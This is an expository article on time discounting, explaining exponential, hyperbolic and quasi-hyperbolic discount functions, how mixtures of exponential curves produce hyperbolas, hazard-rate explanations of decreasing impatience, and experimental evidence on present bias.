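# One discount factor or several: modelling how people weigh the future

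## The question and the terms it needs

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a small payment today or a larger one next week. People usually give a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it, which economists and psychologists call discounting. The standard model in economics describes a person's discounting with one number. Rival models use several numbers at once for the same person, some representing steep discounting and others mild discounting, and their proponents argue that the combination explains choices better.

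Suppose someone would rather have 10 euros now than 12 euros tomorrow, but would rather have 12 euros in eleven days than 10 euros in ten days. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the field, cites experiments that found this pattern in humans and in pigeons. Nobody with a single discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward's value once for each day of delay, can have both preferences. Let u(x) be the value of x euros received at once. She then compares u(10) with γ·u(12) in the first choice, and γ¹⁰·u(10) with γ¹¹·u(12) in the second. Dividing both sides of the second comparison by γ¹⁰ gives the first, so her answers must match. If value is proportional to money, taking the 10 today means that γ is below 10/12, or about 0.83, while waiting for the 12 later means that γ is above it.

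### Discount functions

A discount function, D(t), is the weight a person gives to a reward after a delay t, relative to the same reward now. D(0) is therefore 1, and a plan that yields consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on has the value D(0)u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + … Three forms of D recur in the literature:

- exponential: D(t) = γ^t
- hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)
- quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every delay of one period or more

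The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value to a person that remains after each unit of delay. The discount rate r expresses this as a proportional loss per unit of time, with γ = e^(-r), so a factor of 0.9 a day corresponds to a rate of about 0.105. Many economists instead write γ = 1/(1 + ρ) and call ρ the discount rate, which makes little difference when rates are small. A factor also implies a horizon of roughly 1/(1-γ) periods, the sum of the weights γ^t over an endless future. The horizon is ten days for a daily factor of 0.9 and a hundred days for 0.99, and in both cases a reward that far off keeps a little over a third of its value. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, whereas a cut-off horizon counts rewards fully up to a fixed delay and ignores any that come later.

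In these terms, the woman's choice today implies a horizon shorter than six days, and her choice about next week implies one longer than six days.

Either of the other two formulas can describe her choices. Under the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.25 per day, 12 euros tomorrow are worth 9.6 now, less than the 10 on offer. When the payments are ten and eleven days away, they are worth 2.86 and 3.20, so she chooses the 12 euros. Value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, with a payment keeping 80% of its value over the first day of delay and 93% between the tenth day and the eleventh. The quasi-hyperbolic formula produces the same two choices by applying an extra discount, β, to every future payment. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, tomorrow's 12 euros are worth about 9.5 now, so she takes the 10. When both payments are in the future, β applies to both and cancels out, leaving only the mild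 daily discount δ, so she chooses the 12 euros.

### What Samuelson, Strotz and Koopmans showed

In the century before 1937, economists explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives. John Rae, whose 1834 book made intertemporal choice a subject of its own, listed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Paul Samuelson's 1937 article *A Note on Measurement of Utility* replaced these motives with a single parameter.

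*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that discounting was a means to an end in that article. Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction an extra unit of income brings. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a period while the remainder earns interest, and maximises the exponentially discounted total of satisfaction. Given the discount rate, one can then work out the shape of the utility function from the path of spending. Samuelson was already inferring what someone values from what she does, and the constant rate, which he assumed "for simplicity", helped make the inference possible. He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a total, and he disavowed any connection between his utility and welfare. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's rapid adoption to its simplicity and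 its similarity to the compound interest formula, since no body of evidence supported it.

Samuelson noticed that his imaginary spender, if she reconsidered halfway through, would confirm her original plan. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz asked which discount functions guarantee this. He considered a consumer who divides a fixed stock over a stretch of time, knows the future with certainty, and weights each date by its distance from the present. Her best plan equalises discounted marginal utility across dates, so D(t)·u′(c_t) is the same for every t. The plan thus fixes the ratio of marginal utilities on two neighbouring dates s and s+1 at D(s+1)/D(s). When she plans again at a later time τ, both dates are closer by τ, and the ratio she wants is D(s+1-τ)/D(s-τ). She will keep to the old plan, whatever the dates, only if D(t+1)/D(t) is the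 same at every delay, which makes D exponential. Strotz called this the harmony case. In his illustration, an exponential discounter does not revise her plan because she gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as she will in 1957.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of disharmony. Buying a gym membership is worth -1, exercising in the next period is worth -16, and the benefit one period later is worth 30. Someone who discounts by 1/(1+t) values the whole plan at -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and going home at 0, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, she values exercising at -16 + 30/2 = -1 and going home at 0, so she goes home. Strotz thought a person who foresaw this could either bind herself in advance or pick the best plan among those she would actually carry out.

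In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans supplied a different kind of foundation by deriving the discounted sum from conditions on how a person ranks whole streams of consumption. The two most important conditions are independence and stationarity. Independence requires that periods in which two streams are identical make no difference to the ranking, so last night's Italian dinner has no bearing on tonight's choice of restaurant. Stationarity requires that if two streams begin alike, deleting the shared first period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Because the discounted sum follows from the conditions, a critic who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The derivation is not evidence that people satisfy the conditions, and Koopmans himself conceded that independence was not very realistic. Frederick and colleagues describe his aim as showing that, under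 stated conditions, a person must logically prefer earlier utility to later.

A later theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1982), which Fievet also discusses, shows that choices between single dated payments don't determine a unique discount factor. If γ^t·u(x) ranks all such payments correctly, so does its square, (γ²)^t·u(x)². A factor of 0.9 with utility function u therefore predicts the same choices as a factor of 0.81 with u². Estimating a discount factor from such choices requires an assumption about how value grows with money. The choices can still test the exponential form itself, because no u lets a single γ produce the two answers about 10 and 12 euros.

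### Stationarity, invariance and consistency

Koopmans's stationarity concerns what a person prefers at one moment. Strotz's result concerns whether she keeps to a plan as time passes. Writers often treat the two as one property, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates them by adding a third. Three questions bring out the difference:

- A: asked today, do you want 10 today or 12 tomorrow?
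- B: asked today, do you want 10 on day ten or 12 on day eleven?
- C: asked on day ten, do you want 10 at once or 12 on day eleven?

Stationarity means that only the gap between the dates matters, so A and B get the same answer. Time invariance means that the same choice offered later gets the same answer, so A and C agree. Time consistency means that the person keeps her plans, so B and C agree. Halevy's proposition that any two of these properties imply the third then follows almost immediately. If A matches B and A matches C, B must match C, and the same reasoning covers the other two cases. His definitions require the agreement for all amounts and dates, but the proof works in the same way.

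No single one of the properties implies another, as four imaginary people show:

| Person | A | B | C | Property satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts exponentially, always with the same high factor | 12 | 12 | 12 | all three |
| Discounts exponentially, but the factor has dropped by day ten | 12 | 12 | 10 | stationarity only |
| Applies the same hyperbola every day | 10 | 12 | 10 | invariance only |
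| Has rent to pay on day ten | 12 | 10 | 10 | consistency only |

The second person shows why Frederick and colleagues warn, in a footnote, that applying one constant rate to the whole future does not guarantee consistency if that rate changes from one moment to the next. The tenant in the last row has preferences tied to the calendar. Strotz allowed for such preferences with the example of champagne on a birthday, which need not matter more to someone merely because the birthday is closer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar case, about wine on a particular day, to argue that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement but stationarity has none.

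These distinctions also determine what an experiment can establish. Someone who takes the 10 in A and the 12 in B shows decreasing impatience, a greater willingness to wait when both rewards are further off. If they choose the 12 in B and then the 10 in C, they show a preference reversal in the strict sense, a choice that changes only because the rewards are now closer. Most studies ask A and B in one sitting and infer the answer to C, which is valid only under time invariance, and that assumption is far from safe. Of the 61 students who answered B and C differently for the larger stakes in Halevy's main experiment, 25 had given matching answers to A and B.

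### Three meanings of "several horizons"

The phrase can mean, first, that each person has one fixed discount factor, but the factor differs from person to person. A group of such people would split in the same proportion on A and on B, because each member answers both alike. Their average valuation of a reward would nonetheless fall by a smaller and smaller percentage with each equal increase in delay, because the impatient members' valuations soon shrink to almost nothing and the average then depends mostly on the patient members. A curve fitted to group averages can therefore look hyperbolic even when no individual's curve does. To check for this, an experimenter needs enough choices from each person to fit each one separately.

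A person has a *variable discount factor* if she uses a single factor each time she chooses, but that factor may be high on one occasion and low on the next. Evidence for this has to come from asking the same person the same question many times. If her factor varies for reasons unrelated to the delays on offer, she will sometimes answer A and B differently, but the mismatches should run in both directions about equally often. The factor might instead depend on what she is waiting for. Frederick and colleagues observe that if people discount different goods at different rates, one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference", and a general rate of time preference would be meaningless.

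In a *mixture in valuation*, a person uses several discount factors within a single choice. She values each option with a short-sighted factor and a far-sighted one (or with many factors), then adds the results using fixed weights. The proportion of value she keeps per day then rises with the delay, so apart from slips she may take the 10 in A and the 12 in B, but never the 12 in A and the 10 in B. Mismatches in only this direction would be evidence against a single factor that varies over time, but not evidence for a mixture, because a single hyperbolic curve produces them too. Distinguishing the mixture from the hyperbolic curve requires either valuations at many delays, precise enough to compare shapes, or independent evidence of the components, such as neural signals with different timescales or a treatment that changes the weight of one component without changing the others.

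More than one of these possibilities can be true at once. Discount factors could differ between people while each person's factor also drifted from week to week, and data from a single short session could not separate the two effects.

### Predicting choices and describing values

A discount function can predict someone's choices without describing how much she cares about her future. Frederick and colleagues use *time preference* only for preferring utility now to utility later, and *time discounting* for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will arrive and the expectation that one's tastes will change. A woman who takes 10 euros today because she distrusts the promise of 12 tomorrow may have no time preference, but a steep discount function would still fit her choices.

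The difference matters in practice for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function, or what it values, from how it acts. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. Whether the inferred reward function is the agent's real one hardly matters for imitating behaviour, so long as the imitation succeeds, but it matters a great deal for finding out what a person wants. For example, a hyperbola with k = 1 correctly predicts that the gym member buys the membership and that she skips the exercise. An assistant that has learned this curve perfectly would still need to know which of her two valuations to act on when deciding whether to remind her of the session or leave her alone.

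## How averaging exponential curves produces a hyperbola

In a mixture in valuation, a person who applies the discount factors γ₁, γ₂, … with fixed weights w₁, w₂, … has the discount function

D(t) = w₁γ₁^t + w₂γ₂^t + …

The weights are positive and sum to one, so D(0) = 1. Each term is an exponential curve, and a person who used only one of them would fit Samuelson's model. The sum is exponential only if all the discount factors are equal.

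### Two discount factors

Suppose the woman choosing between 10 and 12 euros uses daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95, each weighted 0.5, and that value is proportional to money. Her discount function gives D(1) = 0.725, D(10) ≈ 0.300 and D(11) ≈ 0.285.

| Payment | Value at 0.5 alone | Value at 0.95 alone | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 euros tomorrow | 6 | 11.40 | 8.70 |
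| 10 euros on day ten | 0.010 | 5.99 | 3.00 |
| 12 euros on day eleven | 0.006 | 6.83 | 3.42 |

She takes the 10 euros today but chooses the 12 for the later pair of dates, a reversal that neither factor alone would produce. In today's choice, the factor of 0.5 puts the 10 ahead by 4 euros, while the factor of 0.95 puts the 12 ahead by only 1.40 euros. When the payments are ten and eleven days away, the factor of 0.5 puts the 10 ahead by less than half a cent, while the factor of 0.95 puts the 12 ahead by 84 cents. She starts to prefer waiting once the earlier payment is two days away.

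Her horizon is the weighted average of the two horizons. A factor of 0.5 gives a horizon of two days and a factor of 0.95 gives twenty, so hers is eleven days.

### From many factors to a hyperbola

Now let every factor between 0 and 1 have the same weight. The sum becomes an integral:

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

This is the hyperbola with k = 1, which leaves half of a reward's value after one day and a third after two. For other values of k, the daily factor is γ^k instead of γ, and the integral of γ^(kt) over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.25, for example, the daily factors have a median of about 0.84 and a mean of 0.8, which is the proportion of value left after one day.

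The same result follows from a distribution of discount rates. Let the rates r have an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high rates rare. The weight on each rate is (1/k)e^(-r/k), and

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(-r/k) · e^(-rt) dr = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives both derivations and uses them to build learning algorithms. The two derivations describe the same mixture in different variables, because if r has an exponential distribution with mean k, then e^(-r/k) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The shape of the averaged curve depends on how the rates are distributed. Rates distributed uniformly between 0 and k give the curve (1 - e^(-kt))/(kt), which also flattens with delay but is not a hyperbola.

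An exact hyperbola needs infinitely many factors, but Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, found that a few dozen come close. Even ten equally weighted factors, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, give a weight of 0.087 after ten days, against 0.091 for the hyperbola. After a hundred days, however, their weight is 0.0006 and the hyperbola's is 0.0099, about seventeen times as large. Any finite mixture eventually falls at the constant rate set by its largest factor, while the factors that make up a hyperbola include values arbitrarily close to 1. For the same reason, a hyperbola's horizon is infinite. A person who discounted by 1/(1 + kt) would place an infinite value on one euro a day for ever, although its value is finite under any single factor below 1.

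Gamma distributions extend the result to a larger family of curves. They include the exponential distribution as a special case and have a second parameter that controls the spread of the rates. If the rates have mean b and variance αb, averaging gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)^(b/α)

This is the generalised hyperbola that George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed in 1992, and it reduces to the simple hyperbola when α and b both equal k. As α approaches zero, the distribution narrows to a single rate and the curve becomes the exponential e^(-bt). With a mean rate of 0.25 per day, a reward ten days away has a weight of 0.08 if every rate equals the mean, 0.29 if α is 0.25, and 0.55 if α is 1. The mean sets the person's impatience about the immediate future, and the spread determines how quickly that impatience declines with delay. *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (Wei and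 Wei, 2024) adds a parameter φ that raises every rate by the same amount, which multiplies the curve by e^(-φt) and keeps the discount rate from falling below φ.

### Why the discount rate falls

The reason is the same in all these examples. Write a mixture of rates as D(t) = Σ w_i e^(-r_i t), and let m(t) be the momentary discount rate, the proportional speed at which D is falling at delay t. Then

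m(t) = -D′(t)/D(t) = Σ p_i(t) r_i, where p_i(t) = w_i e^(-r_i t)/D(t)

The momentary rate is thus a weighted mean of the separate rates. The share p_i(t) is the fraction of a delayed reward's remaining value that comes from the rate r_i. At t = 0 the shares equal the fixed weights w_i, but they change with delay because the parts with high rates shrink fastest. In the two-factor example, the factor of 0.5 contributes half the value of an immediate reward, about a third for a reward tomorrow, and less than 0.2% for one ten days away.

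Differentiating m(t) gives the speed of the change:

m′(t) = -[Σ p_i(t) r_i² - (Σ p_i(t) r_i)²]

The bracket is the variance of the rates, with the shares as probabilities. It is positive unless all the value comes from a single rate, so the momentary rate of a mixture of different rates falls at every delay. In the example, it starts at 0.37 per day, halfway between the two rates of 0.69 and 0.05, and at first falls by about 0.10 per day for each day of delay. By day ten it has almost reached the lower rate. For the hyperbola, m(t) is k/(1 + kt), which tends to zero because the mixture includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

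*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) discusses the same property without tying it to a particular formula. Any mixture of two or more different exponential curves has strictly decreasing impatience. The paper also shows that if impatience decreases to the same degree in two different curves, it decreases to a greater degree in their average, so averaging hyperbolas does not bring a person back towards constant impatience.

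### Which curves are mixtures

The quasi-hyperbolic formula is a mixture with only two parts:

D(t) = (1 - β)·0^t + β·δ^t

Since 0⁰ equals 1 and every higher power of zero is 0, the first term adds 1 - β to the weight of an immediate reward and nothing to the weight of later ones, which gives exactly the beta-delta weights. If β is 0.8, a fifth of the weight is on a discount factor of zero, which counts only the present period. The match is exact only when time is divided into periods. In continuous time, a factor of zero corresponds to an infinite discount rate, and the nearest equivalent is a mixture of an ordinary rate and a very high one. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (Tan, Wei and Zhou, 2018) lists such two-rate mixtures under the name "pseudo-exponential discounting".

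A theorem that Sergei Bernstein published in the late 1920s identifies which discount functions in continuous time are mixtures of exponentials. As Tan and colleagues restate it, a function qualifies if and only if it is continuous and has derivatives of every order at all positive delays, and those derivatives alternate in sign. The curve must fall, flatten as it falls, flatten less and less quickly, and so on through all the higher derivatives. Mathematicians call such a curve completely monotone.

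According to Wei and Wei, most discount functions in common use pass this test, including some that do not look like averages. For instance, D(t) = e^(e^(-ct) - 1) expands into a mixture of exponentials with rates 0, c, 2c, 3c and so on, with weights of about 0.37, 0.37, 0.18, 0.06 and then ever smaller amounts. The formula D(t) = e^(-at^q) is a mixture only if the exponent q is at most 1. Tan and colleagues include it for every positive q, but with q = 2 the curve starts flat and then steepens, which violates Bernstein's condition at short delays.

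Felix Hausdorff had proved the counterpart for whole periods in 1921. His test uses the drops in the discount function from each period to the next, then the differences between successive drops, then the differences between those, and so on, always subtracting the later value from the earlier. The function is a mixture of factors between 0 and 1 if and only if none of these numbers is negative. A sequence that begins 1, 0.9, 0.5 fails because the second drop (0.4) is larger than the first (0.1). A mixture always passes, because the drop after period t is Σ w_i γ_i^t (1 - γ_i), the next difference is Σ w_i γ_i^t (1 - γ_i)², and each further step adds another factor of (1 - γ_i), so no term can be negative. Hausdorff's achievement was to prove the converse, that any function that passes is a mixture.

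In both settings, an exact curve also determines its weights uniquely. This is of limited use, because mixtures with very different weights can produce nearly identical curves over ordinary delays, as the ten factors and the hyperbola did over ten days.

A discount function must show decreasing impatience to be a mixture of exponentials, but decreasing impatience is not enough. For example, someone who discounts by 30% a day for the first five days and by 10% a day after that has decreasing impatience, but no mixture of exponentials can describe her. A mixture's overall rate can stay constant over the first five days only if the variance of the rates in it is zero, which means that there is only one rate. That rate would also apply from the sixth day on, so her discounting could not fall to 10%.

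Replacing exponential curves with cut-off horizons removes almost all of these restrictions. In a mixture of cut-offs, D(t) is the total weight on horizons of t days or longer, since a shorter cut-off ignores the reward. Any discount function that starts at 1 and never rises can be built this way, with a weight of D(T) - D(T + 1) on a cut-off at T days, for each T, and any remaining weight on an unlimited horizon. Half of the weight on a cut-off at day ten and half on one at day eleven would even make a person prefer 12 euros tomorrow to 10 today (12 against 10), but 10 euros on day ten to 12 on day eleven (10 against 6). The claim that people combine several cut-off horizons is compatible with every pattern of patience except caring more about a reward because it comes later. The claim that they combine exponential curves rules out many more patterns, so it is easier to refute.

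### What a fixed mixture cannot produce

Increasing impatience is the clearest case, because a discount rate that rose with delay would require a negative variance.

The same weights must also apply to every amount. If both payments are a thousand times larger, the woman in the example values 12,000 euros tomorrow at 8,700 and takes the 10,000 now, just as she took the 10. Fedus and colleagues point out that people's discount rates vary with the size of the reward, so a person who changes her answer over a million dollars might not do so over one dollar. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, cite experiments in which larger payoffs lost proportionally less value through delay. The mixture could still fit this difference if the utility function u made 12,000 euros exceed 10,000 in value by a larger proportion than 12 exceeds 10. The extra patience would then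 come from u alone and not from the several horizons.

Gains and losses must also share a discount function. The mixture above implies that the woman would rather pay 12 euros tomorrow than 10 today, because she counts tomorrow's payment as a loss of only 8.70 euros. Modelling someone who is impatient for gains but prefers to pay bills early requires separate weights for gains and losses, or an explanation that does not involve discounting.

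### An unknown risk of losing the reward

A weighted average of exponential curves need not represent a person's tastes. In *Weighted discounting*, Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020) note that these averages can describe a group of people, a person who does not know which rate to use, or a person with a bias towards the present. Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, proposed that they could also result from uncertainty about whether a reward will arrive.

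Let the hazard rate λ be the chance per unit of time that a promised reward disappears, given that it is still available. If λ is known and constant, the chance that the reward is still available after a delay t is e^(-λt). *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) argues that a risk-neutral recipient (one who cares only about the average payoff) should then discount exponentially. A recipient who does not know λ should average the survival curves for all possible values, weighting each by its probability. If her belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is 1/(1 + kt), by the derivation above with λ in place of r. She may then discount hyperbolically even if she is perfectly patient. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* states explicitly that Sozou's assumptions leave out any dislike of waiting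 itself.

The shares p_i(t) are now the probabilities that a Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, assigns to each hazard after the reward has survived to time t. Suppose that half of all promises have a 50% chance of lapsing each day and the other half a 5% chance. The average survival curve is again the two-factor mixture. A promise that still stands on day ten has a 99.8% probability of belonging to the reliable half, because almost all the others have lapsed. Under the exponential belief, the expected hazard falls from k at the start to k/(1 + kt) at time t, which is the momentary discount rate of the hyperbola.

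Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, extends the argument to hazards that grow with time, as the risk of death does. In his model, people differ in frailty, and each person learns about her own by staying alive. If she learns fast enough, her expected hazard can fall even though ageing raises her actual one. When her initial belief is exponential and ageing raises the hazard by a proportion b per unit of time, her expected hazard falls if and only if it starts above b. Young people's risk of death probably does not meet this condition, because it is well below 1% a year, while adult mortality rises by nearly a tenth with each year of age. Broken promises fit the model better, and Halevy intends "uncertain lifetime" to cover them.

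### When changing one's mind is reasonable

The woman has planned to wait for 12 euros on day eleven, but on day ten she learns that she can have 10 immediately. If the mixture describes her tastes, the two weights are still one half each on day ten. She values tomorrow's 12 euros at 8.70, so she takes the 10. If the mixture describes her beliefs about a risky promise, she has seen the promise survive for ten days and now gives it a 95% chance of surviving one more. The 12 euros are worth 11.39 to her, so she waits as planned.

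At the start, these two women have identical discount functions and make identical choices between dated payments. Their choices diverge on day ten because a promise's survival is evidence about its reliability, whereas a person learns nothing new about her tastes by reaching day ten. A reward V at date T and a larger reward V′ at a later date T′ have the initial values V·D(T) and V′·D(T′). If both are still available at time τ, learning divides each value by D(τ), so their ranking doesn't change. Halevy proves that a Bayesian whose pure time preference is exponential keeps to her plans whatever the hazard. This Bayesian shows decreasing impatience if and only if the hazard she expects falls with time, and her preferences are then time consistent but not time invariant.

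He illustrates this with two types of promise, one always kept and the other never kept. A subject comparing a certain reward today with a promised one discounts the promise once for the chance that it is worthless. When both rewards lie in the future, the same doubt applies to both and cancels out. Her choices fit the beta-delta model, with the discount factor of zero now representing the worthless promises. Once the earlier reward arrives, she knows that the promise is good, so she has no reason to abandon the later, larger reward.

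Suppose that on day ten a stranger makes her a new offer of 10 euros now or 12 tomorrow. She has not seen this promise last, so she may reasonably take the stranger's 10 while still waiting for the original payer's 12. An observer who recorded only the dates and amounts would see a contradiction.

Dasgupta and Maskin object that Sozou's model cannot explain the changes of mind that economists use hyperbolic discounting to explain. In their example, from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, a person decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, then postpones it as 1 April approaches. They argue that the model predicts the opposite. If the task has not gone away by the end of March, she should expect a lower hazard than before, discount less, and be more determined not to postpone it. They are right that the model does not explain the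 postponement, but a full Bayesian would not become more determined either. In February she already allowed for what she would know if the task survived until April, so her ranking does not change. Their prediction fits someone who treats her current estimate of the hazard as certain. With an estimate of 0.25 per day, she would value 12 euros a day later at 9.35 and choose the earlier 10, whatever the dates. After ten days of survival, her estimate would be 0.07 and she would switch to the 12.

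Unlike uncertainty about a hazard, uncertainty about the discount rate itself does not protect a person from reversals. Halevy credits this observation to Omar Azfar. Someone who averages over the rates she might adopt, using the same weights each time she chooses, is in the same position as the woman with mixed tastes.

A change of mind can still be reasonable if the date of the reward is uncertain. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that waits for berries to ripen while crows may eat them first. Suppose that raspberries worth 10 should ripen on day two and blackberries worth 13 on day six. Each bush has a 10% chance of ripening on each earlier day, and the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 8.7 and the raspberries 8.4. If neither has ripened early, by day two the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries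 9.7, because the blackberries have lost part of their chance of ripening early. The bird is right to switch to the raspberries, and it would gain nothing by committing to the blackberries in advance.

The same impulse misleads an animal when the arrival times are certain. In experiments from the 1970s that Dasgupta and Maskin review, pigeons chose between a small, early portion of food and a larger, later one, and could change their choice before the small portion arrived. Many that had chosen the larger portion switched to the smaller one. Over repeated rounds, a large fraction of those birds learned to peck a key that prevented them from switching.

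## What choice experiments show about impatience

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would have to receive later to be as happy as if they got 15 dollars immediately. According to Frederick and colleagues, the median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. If value is proportional to money, these answers imply annual discount rates of 345% over the month, 120% over the year and 19% over the ten years. The one-month answer implies that a reward keeps 75% of its value when delayed by a month. Someone who applied that same discount to every month would have asked for about 474 dollars after a year.

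These answers do not strictly rule out a single discount factor, because each delay came with a different amount of money. A suitable utility function can reconcile them with any factor below 1, but extra dollars would then have to become more valuable to people the more they already had, and economists usually assume the opposite. A cleaner test keeps the amounts fixed and moves both dates, as in the choice between 10 and 12 euros. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein ran such a test with 36 people in 1995. As the delays to both rewards became shorter, 34 of them switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

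Other psychologists worked out the shape of the curve. In the 1980s James Mazur let pigeons choose between a small portion of food after a fixed delay and a larger portion after a delay that he adjusted until a bird chose the two equally often. An exponential discounter would accept the same extra wait for the larger portion however long the fixed delay was. Under the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), a small portion after delay d is worth the same as one three times as large after delay 3d + 2/k, so the extra wait should grow with d. Mazur found that it did. In the 1990s Leonard Green, Joel Myerson and their colleagues fitted curves to people's choices between hypothetical sums. A hyperbola with its denominator raised to a power, which is the generalised hyperbola in another notation, fitted better than an exponential. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy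 behavior?*, treat it as a general finding that hyperbolic curves fit better in both humans and animals.

The pattern extends beyond students in rich countries. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices in local currencies. They tested for five departures from the standard model, including present bias (an extra preference for immediate rewards, or a β below 1), and found them consistently across the sample.

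### Convex budgets

People may choose money today over a later payment because they doubt the experimenter will pay or want to avoid another trip, rather than because they are impatient. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) introduced what became the standard method for dealing with these problems while also measuring the utility function.

In a convex budget, a participant divides a sum between two dates. Each dollar she gives up on the sooner date adds r dollars on the later one. If an extra dollar were always worth the same to her, she would put everything on one date, so the way she spreads the money shows how quickly its value to her tapers off. Suppose that a payment of x has utility x^α, with α below 1, and that she discounts quasi-hyperbolically. Her best division then satisfies

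ln(x_soon / x_late) = (ln r + k·ln δ + ln β) / (α - 1)

where k is the number of days between the payments and the term ln β appears only if the sooner payment is due today. The experimenter can estimate α by varying r, δ by varying k, and β by moving the sooner date from today to a later day.

Andreoni and Sprenger gave each participant a researcher's business card in case a payment failed to arrive. They also split the participation fee between the two payment dates, so that participants would receive money on both dates whatever they chose. With these precautions, they found no present bias overall. Halevy reports that 17% of Andreoni and Sprenger's participants showed decreasing impatience.

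One possible reason is that payments made "today" did not arrive soon enough. Andreoni and Sprenger paid by cheque, and the earliest payments reached participants' mailboxes by five that afternoon. *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, compared payment straight after the session with payment at the close of the same business day. Participants showed clear present bias only when the money came straight away. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found the same tendency across many such experiments. They also cite work by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially weakened present bias.

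But immediate cash does not always produce much present bias. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) paid 75 participants in cash in the laboratory. The participants divided budgets of 20 dollars between dates three weeks apart. They put 54 cents more on the sooner date when it was today than when it was three weeks away. Three weeks later, they put 47 cents more on the sooner date than they had planned. Chance could account for either difference. The estimate of β was 0.974 from all the choices and 0.988 from those with a three-week delay.

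### Why money today is a poor stand-in for consumption today

Discounting models describe how people value consumption at different dates, but people seldom spend money on the day they receive it. Suppose a woman choosing between 10 euros today and 12 tomorrow has 50 euros in her purse. However badly she wants a 10-euro lunch today, she can pay for it from her purse, wait for the 12 euros and end up 2 euros better off. Someone who can borrow and save freely should always take the payment that is worth more at market interest rates and then spend whenever she likes. From her choices, an experimenter would learn about the rates at which she can borrow and save, but nothing about her patience. A person with a β near 1 for money can therefore still have a strong present bias for consumption.

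People do not follow this reasoning closely. Sprenger knew of only one experimental test of it, in which Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams explained the whole argument to participants and told them the interest rates available elsewhere. This changed the participants' choices only a little. Augenblick and colleagues estimated that the participants they paid in cash discounted money at between 40% and 140% a year (95% confidence interval), well above ordinary interest rates. Choices about money thus seem to reflect a mixture of patience, access to credit and habits of handling cash, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

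Choices can also reflect a temporary need for cash. A person who urgently needs money will take it today and may answer differently once the need has passed. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 of the 117 students refused every delayed payment in at least one of two sessions held four weeks apart, preferring 100 dollars at once even to 110 a week later. Only four of the 25 gave the same answers in both sessions. Of the 37 students who turned out to be less patient than they had planned, 18 were among these 25. A shortage of money could explain their choices without any present bias.

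Choices about money still predict some behaviour outside the laboratory. Story and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which smokers discounted money more steeply than non-smokers, by a little over half a standard deviation. The few studies that compared how smokers and non-smokers discount hypothetical illness found no significant difference. The link between smoking and discounting money may reflect a general impatience, or circumstances such as a low income that affect both smoking and the need for cash.

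### Work, food and health

Augenblick and colleagues avoided the problems with money by asking people to schedule tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of transcribing blurred Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars in the last week, so participants could affect only when they worked. They could not save or borrow completed tasks. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. For example, doing one more task in week 2 might remove half a task, or one and a half, from week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then picked one decision from either week, and the participant had to carry it out.

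The 80 people in the main analysis assigned about 9% more work to week 2 when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on the day itself. In Halevy's terms, this is a failure of time consistency. Augenblick and colleagues later offered participants a way to make their earlier decisions more likely to count, and 59% accepted it when it was free, though hardly any would pay for it. Those who had shown present bias about work tended to accept, and the others did not. This is evidence against treating the changes of plan as careless errors, because someone whose answers vary at random has no reason to commit to her earlier decisions.

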